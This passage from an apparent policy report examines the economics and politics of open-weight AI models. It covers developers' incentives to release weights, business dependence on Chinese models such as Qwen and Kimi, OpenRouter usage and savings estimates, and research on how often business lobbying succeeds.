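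The result changes when anyone can download the weights free. The developer then takes no share of revenue, so it has no fee to raise and, in this game, no reason to spend on safety. The user supplies all the safety and chooses a level of 0.5. A floor of 0.49 therefore changes nothing, but a floor of 0.8 cuts the user's payoff from 0.25 to 0.16, and the user cannot pass any of that loss back to the developer. Such a user has good reason to want strict duties on developers, unless the developer is abroad and would ignore them.

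### Lock-in and competition between users

A single-round game leaves out the experience a business gains with one AI model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second period, in which a rival developer appears. The business has learned to work with the first model, which makes it easier to keep using, but the first developer's disclosures make the rival's model easier to adopt. The business stays if its experience helps it at least as much as the disclosures would help it adopt the rival's model.

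When experience matters little, the first developer charges a high fee, opens its model fully and lets the user leave. When experience matters more, the developer still charges a high fee but withholds information. When it matters a great deal, the developer lowers its fee to encourage use, because it expects to earn the money back later.

A law requiring full openness removes the reason for that low fee, since the user will leave anyway. With the values that Xu and colleagues use in their graphs, the law can raise or lower the user's profit over the two periods. It raises profit from 19.0 to 35.5 if learning has a strength of 0.20 on their scale, but lowers it from 42.7 to 35.5 if the strength is 0.26. Xu and colleagues use the term "openness trap" for cases where the law leaves society as a whole worse off, and find that the trap can disappear if users can carry their experience to another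 model. A business that keeps its tests and tools portable is therefore more likely to gain from an openness mandate.

These games have only one user, so they don't show what happens when competitors get the same cheap model. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model two downstream firms that compete for customers and fine-tune a closed model on its provider's servers. As computing becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the downstream firms' profits can fall. Something similar could happen with open weights. If every travel site cut the cost of its support assistant by the same amount, some of the saving would go to travellers, so a ban would cost each site less than the increase in its computing bill. A ban would cost the sites more if it didn't apply to their foreign competitors.

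### Why chip makers and cloud companies gain from cheap models

Chips and cloud computing are complements of AI models, so a lower price for models raises demand for chips and cloud computing. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a business and requires $5 of computing. If a developer charges $6 for the model, the total is $11, so the business doesn't go ahead and the cloud company sells nothing. If the weights are free, the cloud company sells the computing and could raise its price from $5 to as much as $10, unless competing hosts drive it back down.

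A company that sells the complement may therefore give the model away. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, does this with Qwen. Qiu and colleagues treat the side benefit e as reputation, but it could also represent cloud income. In their weak-model case, raising e from 10 to about 26 percent of revenue would let the developer earn as much by giving the whole model away as by keeping it closed. The user's payoff would rise from 0.05 to 0.32 without any regulation, but users would depend on the developer's other business continuing to pay for the model.

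Developers have other reasons to give models away. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, they can learn from what outsiders build and use it in the next version, though rivals can learn from the same release. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that large companies might try to dominate the open-source ecosystem to strengthen their position elsewhere.

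Cheaper models help chip makers only if usage grows enough to offset the drop in computing needed per use. Investors doubted that it would in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reportedly needed far less computing than its rivals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent in the days when the market reacted. Yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026. That growth had many causes, including spending by developers of closed models, so it shows only that cheap open models did not make demand for chips collapse.

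After the release of Kimi K3, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6 percent, while those of the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1 and 17.1 percent. Alibaba, which sells many other products, fell only 0.7 percent. These falls fit Taboga's argument that free weights move profits to whoever owns the scarce products around the model. But they are weak evidence for it, because investors were already revaluing chip stocks and the war between the United States and Iran escalated in the same days.

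Cloud companies also have mixed interests. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all own stakes in closed developers, so a free model can raise demand for their servers while reducing the value of those stakes. Chip makers want cheap models, which a price war between closed developers would also provide. Open weights keep prices low more dependably, because any host can offer the same model.

That pressure on prices also helps businesses that have never used an open model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a credible open alternative limits what a closed developer can charge, even if no customer switches. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed about as well as GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. A ban could raise costs for many customers of closed models, few of whom would think they have a stake in open weights.

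### How well the models fit

Qiu and colleagues' game predicts that developers will tend to open weak models and keep strong ones closed. They compare this prediction with actual releases and find that the best closed models usually outperformed the best open ones of the same period. The comparison wrongly lists Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed, although Google and Alibaba published their weights. Later evidence is mixed. Meta published Llama's weights but withheld those of Muse Spark in 2026, as Xu and colleagues note, whereas Moonshot opened Kimi K3 when it ranked third on a leading index of model capability. A large enough side benefit from openness would explain Moonshot's choice, but nobody has measured that benefit, so the game's prediction is hard to disprove.

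The assumption that most favours closed models is that releasing a model at full openness costs q₀, which is everything the model would earn without improvement. Documenting a strong model and managing its risks can be expensive, but publishing a file seems very unlikely to cost that much. If release cost less, developers would open strong models more readily and strict thresholds would do less damage.

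The bargaining matters most for users. The games are a better fit for businesses that pay for a licence or for access through the developer's cloud than for businesses like Airbnb, which pay the developer nothing. Qiu and colleagues also leave out the harm an open model might do, so their results cannot show whether a restriction is worthwhile.

In all of these games, the rule is set from outside and no player spends money to change it. The games estimate what a company would gain or lose from a rule, which is at most an upper limit on what it would sensibly pay to influence that rule. In the weak-model case, the game's single user gains 0.061 from a well-chosen rule and so would have good reason to campaign for it, but if there were a thousand such users, each could leave the campaigning to the others.

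## What broad studies of lobbying say about how often business gets its way

Political scientists have tried to measure whether lobbying works by following many policy disputes at once, so that a few famous victories or scandals don't decide the answer. The main studies are mostly American and predate today's AI industry, but they support three expectations to test against the record on open weights: defenders of an existing policy have the advantage, spending is a poor guide to who wins, and business loses influence as the public pays more attention.

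### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002. They sampled organisations from federal disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue they had dealt with most recently. The sample therefore included obscure matters, such as payments to social workers in nursing homes, as well as trade with China. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", and checked what had happened two and four years later.

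Policy was the same on 68 of the issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the 40 changes, 27 were significant and 13 were modest.

One reason is that the American system offers many chances to block a proposal. Another is that defenders of a policy are nearly always united, while people who wanted change worked against each other on 22 of the issues. People who want to restrict open weights are divided too, since some want tests for every capable model and others want to ban only Chinese ones.

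Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy often reflects earlier lobbying, so a stalemate can benefit the powerful. This applies less to open weights, which are legal in the United States mainly because nobody has passed a law against them.

### Money and the White House

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of the 64 issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could make the comparison. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent. Lobbying can still matter even though both figures are close to half, because large efforts tend to provoke large opposing efforts, and a side that stopped spending might well lose. The measure is also crude, because US disclosure reports give an organisation's total lobbying spending without dividing it by issue. A chip maker's total, for example, would include its lobbying on export controls.

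Only 19 issues had a big imbalance in resources, counting staff, members and money together. Defenders of existing policy had far more resources on seven of them and kept the policy on six. Those seeking change had far more on the other 12 and got some change on five, about the same rate as in the whole sample (40 of 98). Baumgartner and colleagues nonetheless take these results as a sign that the wealthier side tends to win. Resources seem to help defenders more than challengers, though the numbers are small.

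Their statistical model points the same way. It estimates a side's chance of success after two years, with other factors at typical values.

| Circumstance | Side defending existing policy | Side seeking change |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker in resources, relative to its opponents, than 80 percent of sides | 76% | 17% |
| Stronger in resources than 80 percent of sides | 94% | 32% |
| White House not on the opposing side | 88% | 24% |
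| White House on the opposing side | 29% | 6% |

A poorly funded defender of existing policy did much better than a well-funded challenger, unless the president wanted change. The White House figures probably overstate the president's power, since presidents can avoid fights they expect to lose. The 29 percent figure is also based on only 12 issues. Still, no other factor in the model made as much difference as the president's position.

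Pharmaceutical companies and their allies had more resources than the citizen groups they opposed in a dispute over whether African countries could use generic AIDS drugs without paying the patent holders. Congress dropped the proposal to allow this from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. Open-weight businesses could lose in a similar way, because the executive branch can use the Entity List and emergency economic powers without a new vote in Congress. The general figures may therefore overstate these businesses' chances. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably undercounts issues that agencies handle alone, and defenders have fewer opportunities to block a change on those issues.

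### Comments on agency rules

When a US agency writes a rule, it usually publishes a draft, invites comments and must consider them before issuing the final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules and that other comments did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

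Later work makes the picture less clear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no matching change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies preparing to defend the rule in court. A business that hosts open models may therefore be cited throughout a final rule without having changed it.

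Tran and colleagues also provide rare evidence on AI, from 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that AI companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. But the study didn't measure what agencies did with the comments, and companies can also make their case in private meetings.

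Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns of near-identical comments from their study because earlier research had found that these have little measurable effect on final rules. If so, a hundred start-ups in the open-weight coalition would achieve little by sending an agency the same letter. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A joint comment from a chip maker, a university and a software company should therefore do better than one from three hosting companies.

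### Whose preferences predict policy

In 2014 the political scientists Gilens and Page published a much broader test, covering 1,779 policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people on median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite, and counted the prominent interest groups on each side. With all three in one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. The views of average citizens seemed to have almost no effect of their own, and journalists reported this as showing that the United States was an oligarchy.

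Bashir (2015) objected that affluent and average citizens agree too often for the model to separate their influence. Even after corrections for survey error, the correlation between their views was 0.78. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still estimated it at essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. When the two groups disagreed in the real data, each got its way about equally often.

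Gilens and Page responded to the simulation, but Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since found a separate flaw in Gilens's related work. Gilens had looked only at policies where support among two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. This leaves two sets of policies, those that poorer people like more than the affluent do and those that they like less. The first set has more support from poorer people but a lower rate of adoption. Combining the sets can therefore hide a tendency within each set for policies to pass more often when more poorer people support them, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

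The dispute is mostly about average citizens, and the result for business largely holds. Enns reanalysed the data for the public as a whole and got coefficients of 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. These are on a different scale from the original coefficients, and the difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. So both seem to matter, although the 2014 model explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

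These results apply poorly to open weights. Pollsters rarely ask about technical rules, and the data track only 43 prominent interest groups, chosen long before companies began hosting language models. Businesses were also probably divided less often than they are over open weights, where chip makers and hosts may oppose closed developers. The groups' tendency to oppose change does carry over, because it fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found with a different method. Where interest groups took a position, most of them opposed the change on 55 percent of the proposals and favoured it on 36 percent.

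### When the public pays attention

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, is the main source for the idea that business does best when few people are following the issue. It compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them. Political parties therefore leave the subject alone, and organised managers largely get the rules they want. Culpepper attributes their success to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. He concludes in the closing chapter that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares.

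The data from Washington support this only weakly. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, policy changed on 31 percent of low-attention issues and 56 percent of high-attention issues, but the overall relationship between attention and policy change was not statistically significant. Causation may also run the other way, because reporters cover bills that look likely to pass. And a change in policy isn't necessarily a defeat for business.

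Business can win public political fights if voters sympathise with those a policy would hurt. In the Swiss popular votes discussed in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), business groups lost on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized companies. Downstream users could be the group that voters sympathise with in a campaign against restrictions on open models.

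Culpepper also argues that large companies, especially the technology giants, now act more on their own and less through business associations. This lets governments play them off against each other. Once British banks knew that structural reform was coming after the financial crisis, each fought for terms that suited its own business. Hosts, chip makers and cloud companies might do the same if a restriction seemed certain.

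A company can influence a government without lobbying if the government thinks it needs the company's investment. Political scientists call this structural power. Hungary, for example, courted German car makers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. An American government might similarly protect chip makers and give little weight to businesses that could switch to another model.

For open weights, attention will probably vary across the parts of a rule. A proposal to ban Chinese AI makes headlines, but the definition of a derivative model or the level of a capability threshold does not. If Culpepper is right, the coalition should do better on the definitions than on the ban. Attention from Congress can weaken this advantage. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention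 from Congress limited interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not.

### How policies create their own defenders

Four years is a short time to judge whether a coalition can hold back regulation. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies shape later politics, because people plan around a policy, benefit from it and then organise to keep it. This effect is called policy feedback. Eric Patashnik used the idea to study what happened to American reforms after they passed. Airline deregulation lasted partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it and Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares. Few companies had a similar reason to defend the 1986 tax reform, which closed many loopholes, and Congress gradually added new tax breaks.

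As long as open models stay legal, policy feedback should strengthen the coalition, because each year more hosts earn revenue from them and more businesses build products on them. How much depends on switching costs. A business that has spent two years adapting an open model has a lot to protect, like the airlines, while one that can replace the model in an afternoon has little to protect, even though it benefits from openness.

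A restriction would also create defenders, because testing companies would sell the required tests and closed developers would gain customers they wouldn't want to lose. The coalition would then be the side seeking change, which has poorer odds. Restrictions that a president imposes alone may be less durable. In 1997 a legal opinion from the US Interior Department limited the land that mines could use for processing ore. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the mining industry got only one exemption from Congress, but the next administration rescinded the policy.

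### What a serious incident could change

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event gives people who want change the attention they usually lack. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a broad law about liability for oil spills, but it passed one the year after the spill. Much of the law's content came from earlier proposals. Most disasters don't produce a law, and attention soon moves elsewhere.

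So the broad studies suggest the coalition has the advantage before a serious incident involving an open-weight model. Afterwards, it could lose several advantages at once. The public would be watching, and the White House might join the side seeking change. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, White House support for change cut a defender's chances from 88 to 29 percent. The new rule would also be more likely to be sweeping than modest, if their sample is any guide.

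If investigators traced an attack to a downloaded Chinese model, that would help the case of people who already want to ban such models. If they could not tell which model the attackers had used, both sides could claim the incident as evidence. Open models might also have helped the victims, as GLM 5.2 helped Hugging Face analyse the intrusion of July 2026.

Policy feedback would still affect officials' choices. In the months after an attack, a capability threshold would probably be easier to pass than a ban on business use, because a ban would unite companies in opposition while a threshold would divide them.

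## How much businesses depend on open-weight models

Switching costs affect how hard businesses will fight to keep open models. Nobody keeps a register of which companies use these models or how heavily. The most detailed evidence comes from three American companies that Congress investigated in 2026. Surveys, download counts and records from services that route requests to AI models cover far more businesses, but much less precisely.

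### Three companies that use Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. Over seven months, they had collected documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb uses Qwen in its support assistant and, according to Bot Mutiny, uses a fine-tuned version to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". He also said that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on it, but The Information noted that the assistant also uses OpenAI's newest models. The assistant's other models could probably replace Qwen, at a higher cost or with slower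 replies, but Airbnb would have to fine-tune and test another model to keep the summaries.

DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Together, these cost at least $125,000, a tiny sum for a company of DoorDash's size, although the real figure may be far higher. One of its founders described handing lower-level AI work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). DoorDash's research lab reported that Kimi K2.6 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before, but it said the same of Anthropic's newer Fable 5, which is closed.

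DoorDash also told the committees that one of the Chinese models it used was embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. It said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

Anysphere seems to depend most deeply on a Chinese model, because it sells a model built on one. It built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, and advertised performance comparable to that of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned of the Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. To replace it, Anysphere would have to repeat its training on another base model and might not get an equally good result. Anysphere would have the means to resist a ban, since SpaceX was due to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to a July 2026 item on Slashdot.

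The committees chose these companies and called them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb and DoorDash had talked publicly about their Chinese models, and Anysphere's had been in the news, so the three are probably heavier users than most. The chairmen also favour restrictions, and in the headline of their press release they accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted", so they had a reason to stress how embedded the models were. DoorDash was under investigation and had a reason to say it could stop using them quickly. Its six-month estimate is more persuasive than its assurance about the other uses, because the estimate was awkward to admit.

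Both sides agree on why companies choose these models. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the House Select Committee on China acknowledged that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

### Why the broader figures disagree

IANS pointed out that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include them. Researchers therefore have to use other measures, and several use data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's daily records for five months of 2025. Taboga estimated its traffic for selected weeks up to July 2026, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared the number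 of tokens that open models process with their revenue.

Surveys give a much higher figure. In a 2025 evidence review that Meta commissioned, Linux Foundation researchers estimated that about 63 percent of companies actively use open models, according to a post by the software project PyTorch.

| What the figure measures | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies actively using open models | 2025 | About 63% | PyTorch |
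| Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading library of open models | Year before the House report | 41% | Bot Mutiny |
| Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens | May–September 2025 | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| Open models' share of OpenRouter revenue | May–September 2025 | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Share of OpenRouter tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | January 2026 | 62% | Taboga |
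| The same share six months later | July 2026 | 23% | Taboga |
| Open models' share of money spent on OpenRouter | 2026 | About 15% | *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* |

The survey figure is high partly because it counts a company the same way whether it uses an open model for one small experiment or for its entire customer service. Download counts are no better a guide to business use, because a company can serve millions of customers from a single download, and a student or an automated test may download the same file repeatedly without building anything.

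Token counts measure actual use, but a routine request counts as much as a valuable one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers tend to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for high volumes of less valuable work. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* calculates that token counts overstate open models' economic weight about threefold, which implies that open models processed roughly 45 percent of tokens. Spending, by contrast, understates dependence on open models, because a model that does the same job for a sixth of the price counts for a sixth as much, even though the low price is what its users would lose without it.

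The four American developers' share fell from 62 to 23 percent, but the remaining 77 percent includes other companies' closed models as well as open ones. The four developers' closed models still processed almost three times as many tokens in July as in January. Their share fell because total traffic grew nearly eightfold and most of the new traffic went elsewhere. Much of it probably came from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and can use enormous numbers of tokens, so a few popular applications could have changed the figures a great deal.

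All the OpenRouter figures describe an unusual group of buyers. In 2025 the service handled just under 1 percent of the market that Nagle and Yue were studying. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as application developers who want to be able to switch, with large enterprises that negotiate contracts absent. This probably makes open models look more popular than they are. But the figures also leave out companies, such as Airbnb, that run open models on their own or rented servers, which makes open models look less popular. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the 2026 figures are better evidence of fast growth in use than of the total amount.

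### What the $25 billion estimate means

Nagle and Yue estimated that businesses and other users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones. In their data, open models cost about 16 percent as much as closed models and scored about 90 percent as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time open models took to match the best closed model's score on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

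Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that switching would have saved these customers the equivalent of 57 to 80 percent of all revenue on OpenRouter, depending on how they matched the models. They then applied these percentages to three estimates of the whole market's size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, which gave savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion.

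The estimate assumes that only price and benchmark scores matter, which Nagle and Yue acknowledge is untrue. Customers may have stayed with closed models because switching was expensive, they trusted the brand, or they were wary of foreign models. The data can't separate these reasons. If switching would have cost a customer more than it saved, staying was sensible and the estimated saving wasn't really available. Benchmarks also miss reliability, which matters a lot to a company whose customers see the results.

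The $25 billion figure measures savings that businesses did not make, so it would be easy to misuse in a dispute over restrictions. A ban would take away the savings they already have, which Nagle and Yue estimated at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year by modeling a move of existing users from open models to closed ones. Quoting $25 billion as the immediate cost of a ban would overstate it at least twentyfold. A ban would also remove the chance to make the larger savings later, but businesses rarely lobby hard for savings they have so far chosen not to make.

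### Cheap models, open weights and Chinese models

A business may need a cheap model, a model whose weights it can keep and modify, or a particular Chinese model that outperforms the alternatives. The right substitute depends on which of these it needs.

Businesses that only want a low price can often get it from a closed model. Taboga reports the cost of running several models through the same large set of tests after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

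| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests | Speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Closed | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Open | $712 | 177 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | $5,631 | 73 |

A business that moved from GLM-5.2 to Grok 4.5 would have paid about 10 percent less but waited more than three times as long for the same amount of text. Moving from Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised its costs by 41 percent and doubled the speed. The table probably understates what a ban would cost, because open models were still holding down closed developers' prices.

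The business would also pay a one-time cost to move. Taboga lists what makes moving expensive: instructions written for one model, tests tuned to its behavior, accumulated conversation histories, and connections to other software, each with its own passwords and permissions. These costs often protect closed developers from open rivals, but they would also apply to a business moving from an open model to a closed one. Some companies have accepted them, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A forced move back would involve similar work, and Lindy would lose those savings.

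Usage records give mixed evidence on how hard it is for applications to switch models. Only 35.8 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one model. Developers could find it hard to switch, or they could just be satisfied. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* suggests they are satisfied, because it finds that older versions of models lose share inside the applications that use them, which means the applications are switching. It also predicts that large enterprises, which OpenRouter doesn't cover, will switch more slowly once they have tested and approved a model. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, switching can become harder even as prices fall, because a workflow accumulates stored material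 that is tied to one provider.

Some businesses need the weights themselves because they have to keep data on their own machines, work without an internet connection, or retrain a model more thoroughly than a closed developer allows. Taboga compares them to the early business users of open-source software, who tended to have strong engineering teams, very large workloads or strict rules about where data could go. Running a model this way requires suitable chips, specialist staff and constant monitoring, so Taboga considers these businesses an important but small part of the market. Many banks and hospitals also want a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Downloading a model doesn't give them one, but they could get both an open model and a responsible supplier by paying a company to host the model.

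If a government banned only Chinese models, such businesses could turn to American open weights. OpenAI publishes its gpt-oss models, Google its Gemma models and Nvidia its Nemotron models, some with the training data. A business would have to repeat its fine-tuning, but it would still have its examples and tests, and the second attempt should be easier. If a government restricted all capable open models, the business would have no real substitute. It could pay a developer of closed models to fine-tune one on the developer's servers, but it would give up the control that led it to choose open weights.

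Businesses depend on Chinese models in particular because of their quality. The House report says that the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. That difference matters to Anysphere, whose customers can easily compare Cursor with tools built on Claude or GPT. It matters less for summarising a support call, which a weaker model can probably do well enough. This would explain how DoorDash could quickly stop using most of its Chinese models. If quality is the reason, one excellent American release could greatly reduce dependence on Chinese models without reducing dependence on open weights. Downstream users would then have much less reason to oppose a ban on Chinese models, but just as much reason to oppose a general limit on open ones.

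Some businesses depend on Chinese models without knowing it. TechRepublic notes that companies may encounter fine-tuned versions of these models inside other software. Before the developer's discovery, companies that paid for Cursor could not easily have known that Composer 2 came partly from Moonshot. They might object loudly if a ban made the product worse, but were unlikely to lobby in advance to protect a model they had not heard of.

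### The software that runs open models

A business that has a model's weights still needs software to run them. One widely used free program is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. It lets people run models on ordinary computers, partly by storing each weight less precisely so the model takes up less memory. Popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it.

In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined the 7,681 changes that the program's maintainers had accepted by March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files they altered, and used email addresses and public profiles to work out who employed the contributors. Individual contributors made about 65 percent of the changes in the early months but only about 30 percent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work.

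Across the 69 model families with at least five changes each, model developers made 6.7 percent of the changes, and the typical developer contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models. The core team made 34.4 percent, and people whose employers Lee and colleagues could not identify made 30.2 percent. The program supports 36 model designs from Chinese companies, compared with 18 from large American technology companies. American businesses that run a Chinese model on their own machines may therefore depend on a small group of maintainers as well as on the model's developer.

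Hugging Face hired Gerganov and the core team in February 2026. Its engineers had already helped write the tools that convert models into llama.cpp's file format and download them from Hugging Face's library. Lee and colleagues argue that this gives Hugging Face influence over which models are easy to find and run. llama.cpp remains free under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, so a rival team could continue it. But that team would need money and skilled people, and Lee and colleagues say the move to Hugging Face happened partly because there was no lasting source of either.

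Nvidia's influence comes through the code that connects models to chips. Its share of the work on Vulkan, which is meant to run on any company's graphics chips, rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. In one case an Nvidia engineer added support for a feature that works only on Nvidia's hardware. This work helps businesses that own Nvidia chips but could make switching brands harder for them.

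Accepted changes measure engineering work, not how many businesses use the program or who would win a disagreement over it. Many companies that host models on a large scale use other software, such as vLLM, so the study is a better guide to businesses that run small models on their own machines than to Airbnb.

Users' likely allies are the few companies that profit when people use open models. These companies have taken on more of the work of keeping the models usable, much as Olson's theory would predict. If the United States made Hugging Face remove Chinese models, businesses would lose their usual source of new versions, and Hugging Face's library would become less valuable. Hugging Face therefore has a strong reason of its own to oppose such a rule.

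### How large the stakes are

Nagle and Yue estimate that open models already save businesses $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This is the best starting point for estimating what businesses would lose without open models, but it is out of date. Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter has since risen from about 4 percent to about 15 percent. If the savings had grown in proportion, they would now be roughly $1.3 billion to $4.4 billion a year in a market the size of 2025's. The market has grown, so the real figure may be several times higher. This calculation is rough because it assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical and that the price gap between open and closed models has stayed the same. The gap may well have narrowed, since closed models as cheap as Grok 4.5 are now available.

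A few billion dollars is a lot of money, but thousands of businesses share it. Most would probably notice little more than higher software prices, though Anysphere could lose far more.

The estimate also leaves out some of the heaviest users, because Nagle and Yue exclude fine-tuned models and cannot observe those that businesses run on their own machines. These are the models that companies have worked hardest to adapt. The estimate does not include what customers of closed models save because open ones hold prices down. Those savings could be larger than everything else, since most spending still goes to closed models.

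The cost of switching is even less certain. DoorDash's figure of six months covers only one system, and it could mean two engineers working occasionally or a team of thirty. Without an estimate in money, nobody can say how many businesses would find switching expensive enough to pay for lobbying. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, which would at least show which businesses use open models, including some that don't know they do.

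## Lobbying records, public consultations and interviews

If dependence on open models leads businesses to lobby, public records should show some of that lobbying. American companies report what they spend on federal lobbying, political groups report much of what they spend on elections, and federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive. Suppliers of models, chips and computing power are easy to find in these records, but businesses that use the models are much harder to identify, partly because few records show who uses which model.

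### What lobbying filings show

Federal lobbying reports list the issues an organisation worked on and give its total lobbying spending, but they don't divide that total by issue. The organisation doesn't have to disclose which side it took, so a company could name a bill on Chinese AI in its filing without revealing whether it wanted the bill to pass.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

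Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives figures for individual companies in the second quarter.

| Company | Main role in the supply of AI | Lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Develops open and closed models | $5.99 million |
| Oracle | Rents out computing power | $2.00 million |
| Anthropic | Develops closed models | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | $1.25 million |
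| OpenAI | Develops mostly closed models | $1.20 million |

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $4.42 million, but POGO's growth rate implies they spent about $6.1 million in the same quarter. The two tallies may treat outside lobbying firms differently, since those firms file their own reports, so totals from different tallies are hard to compare.

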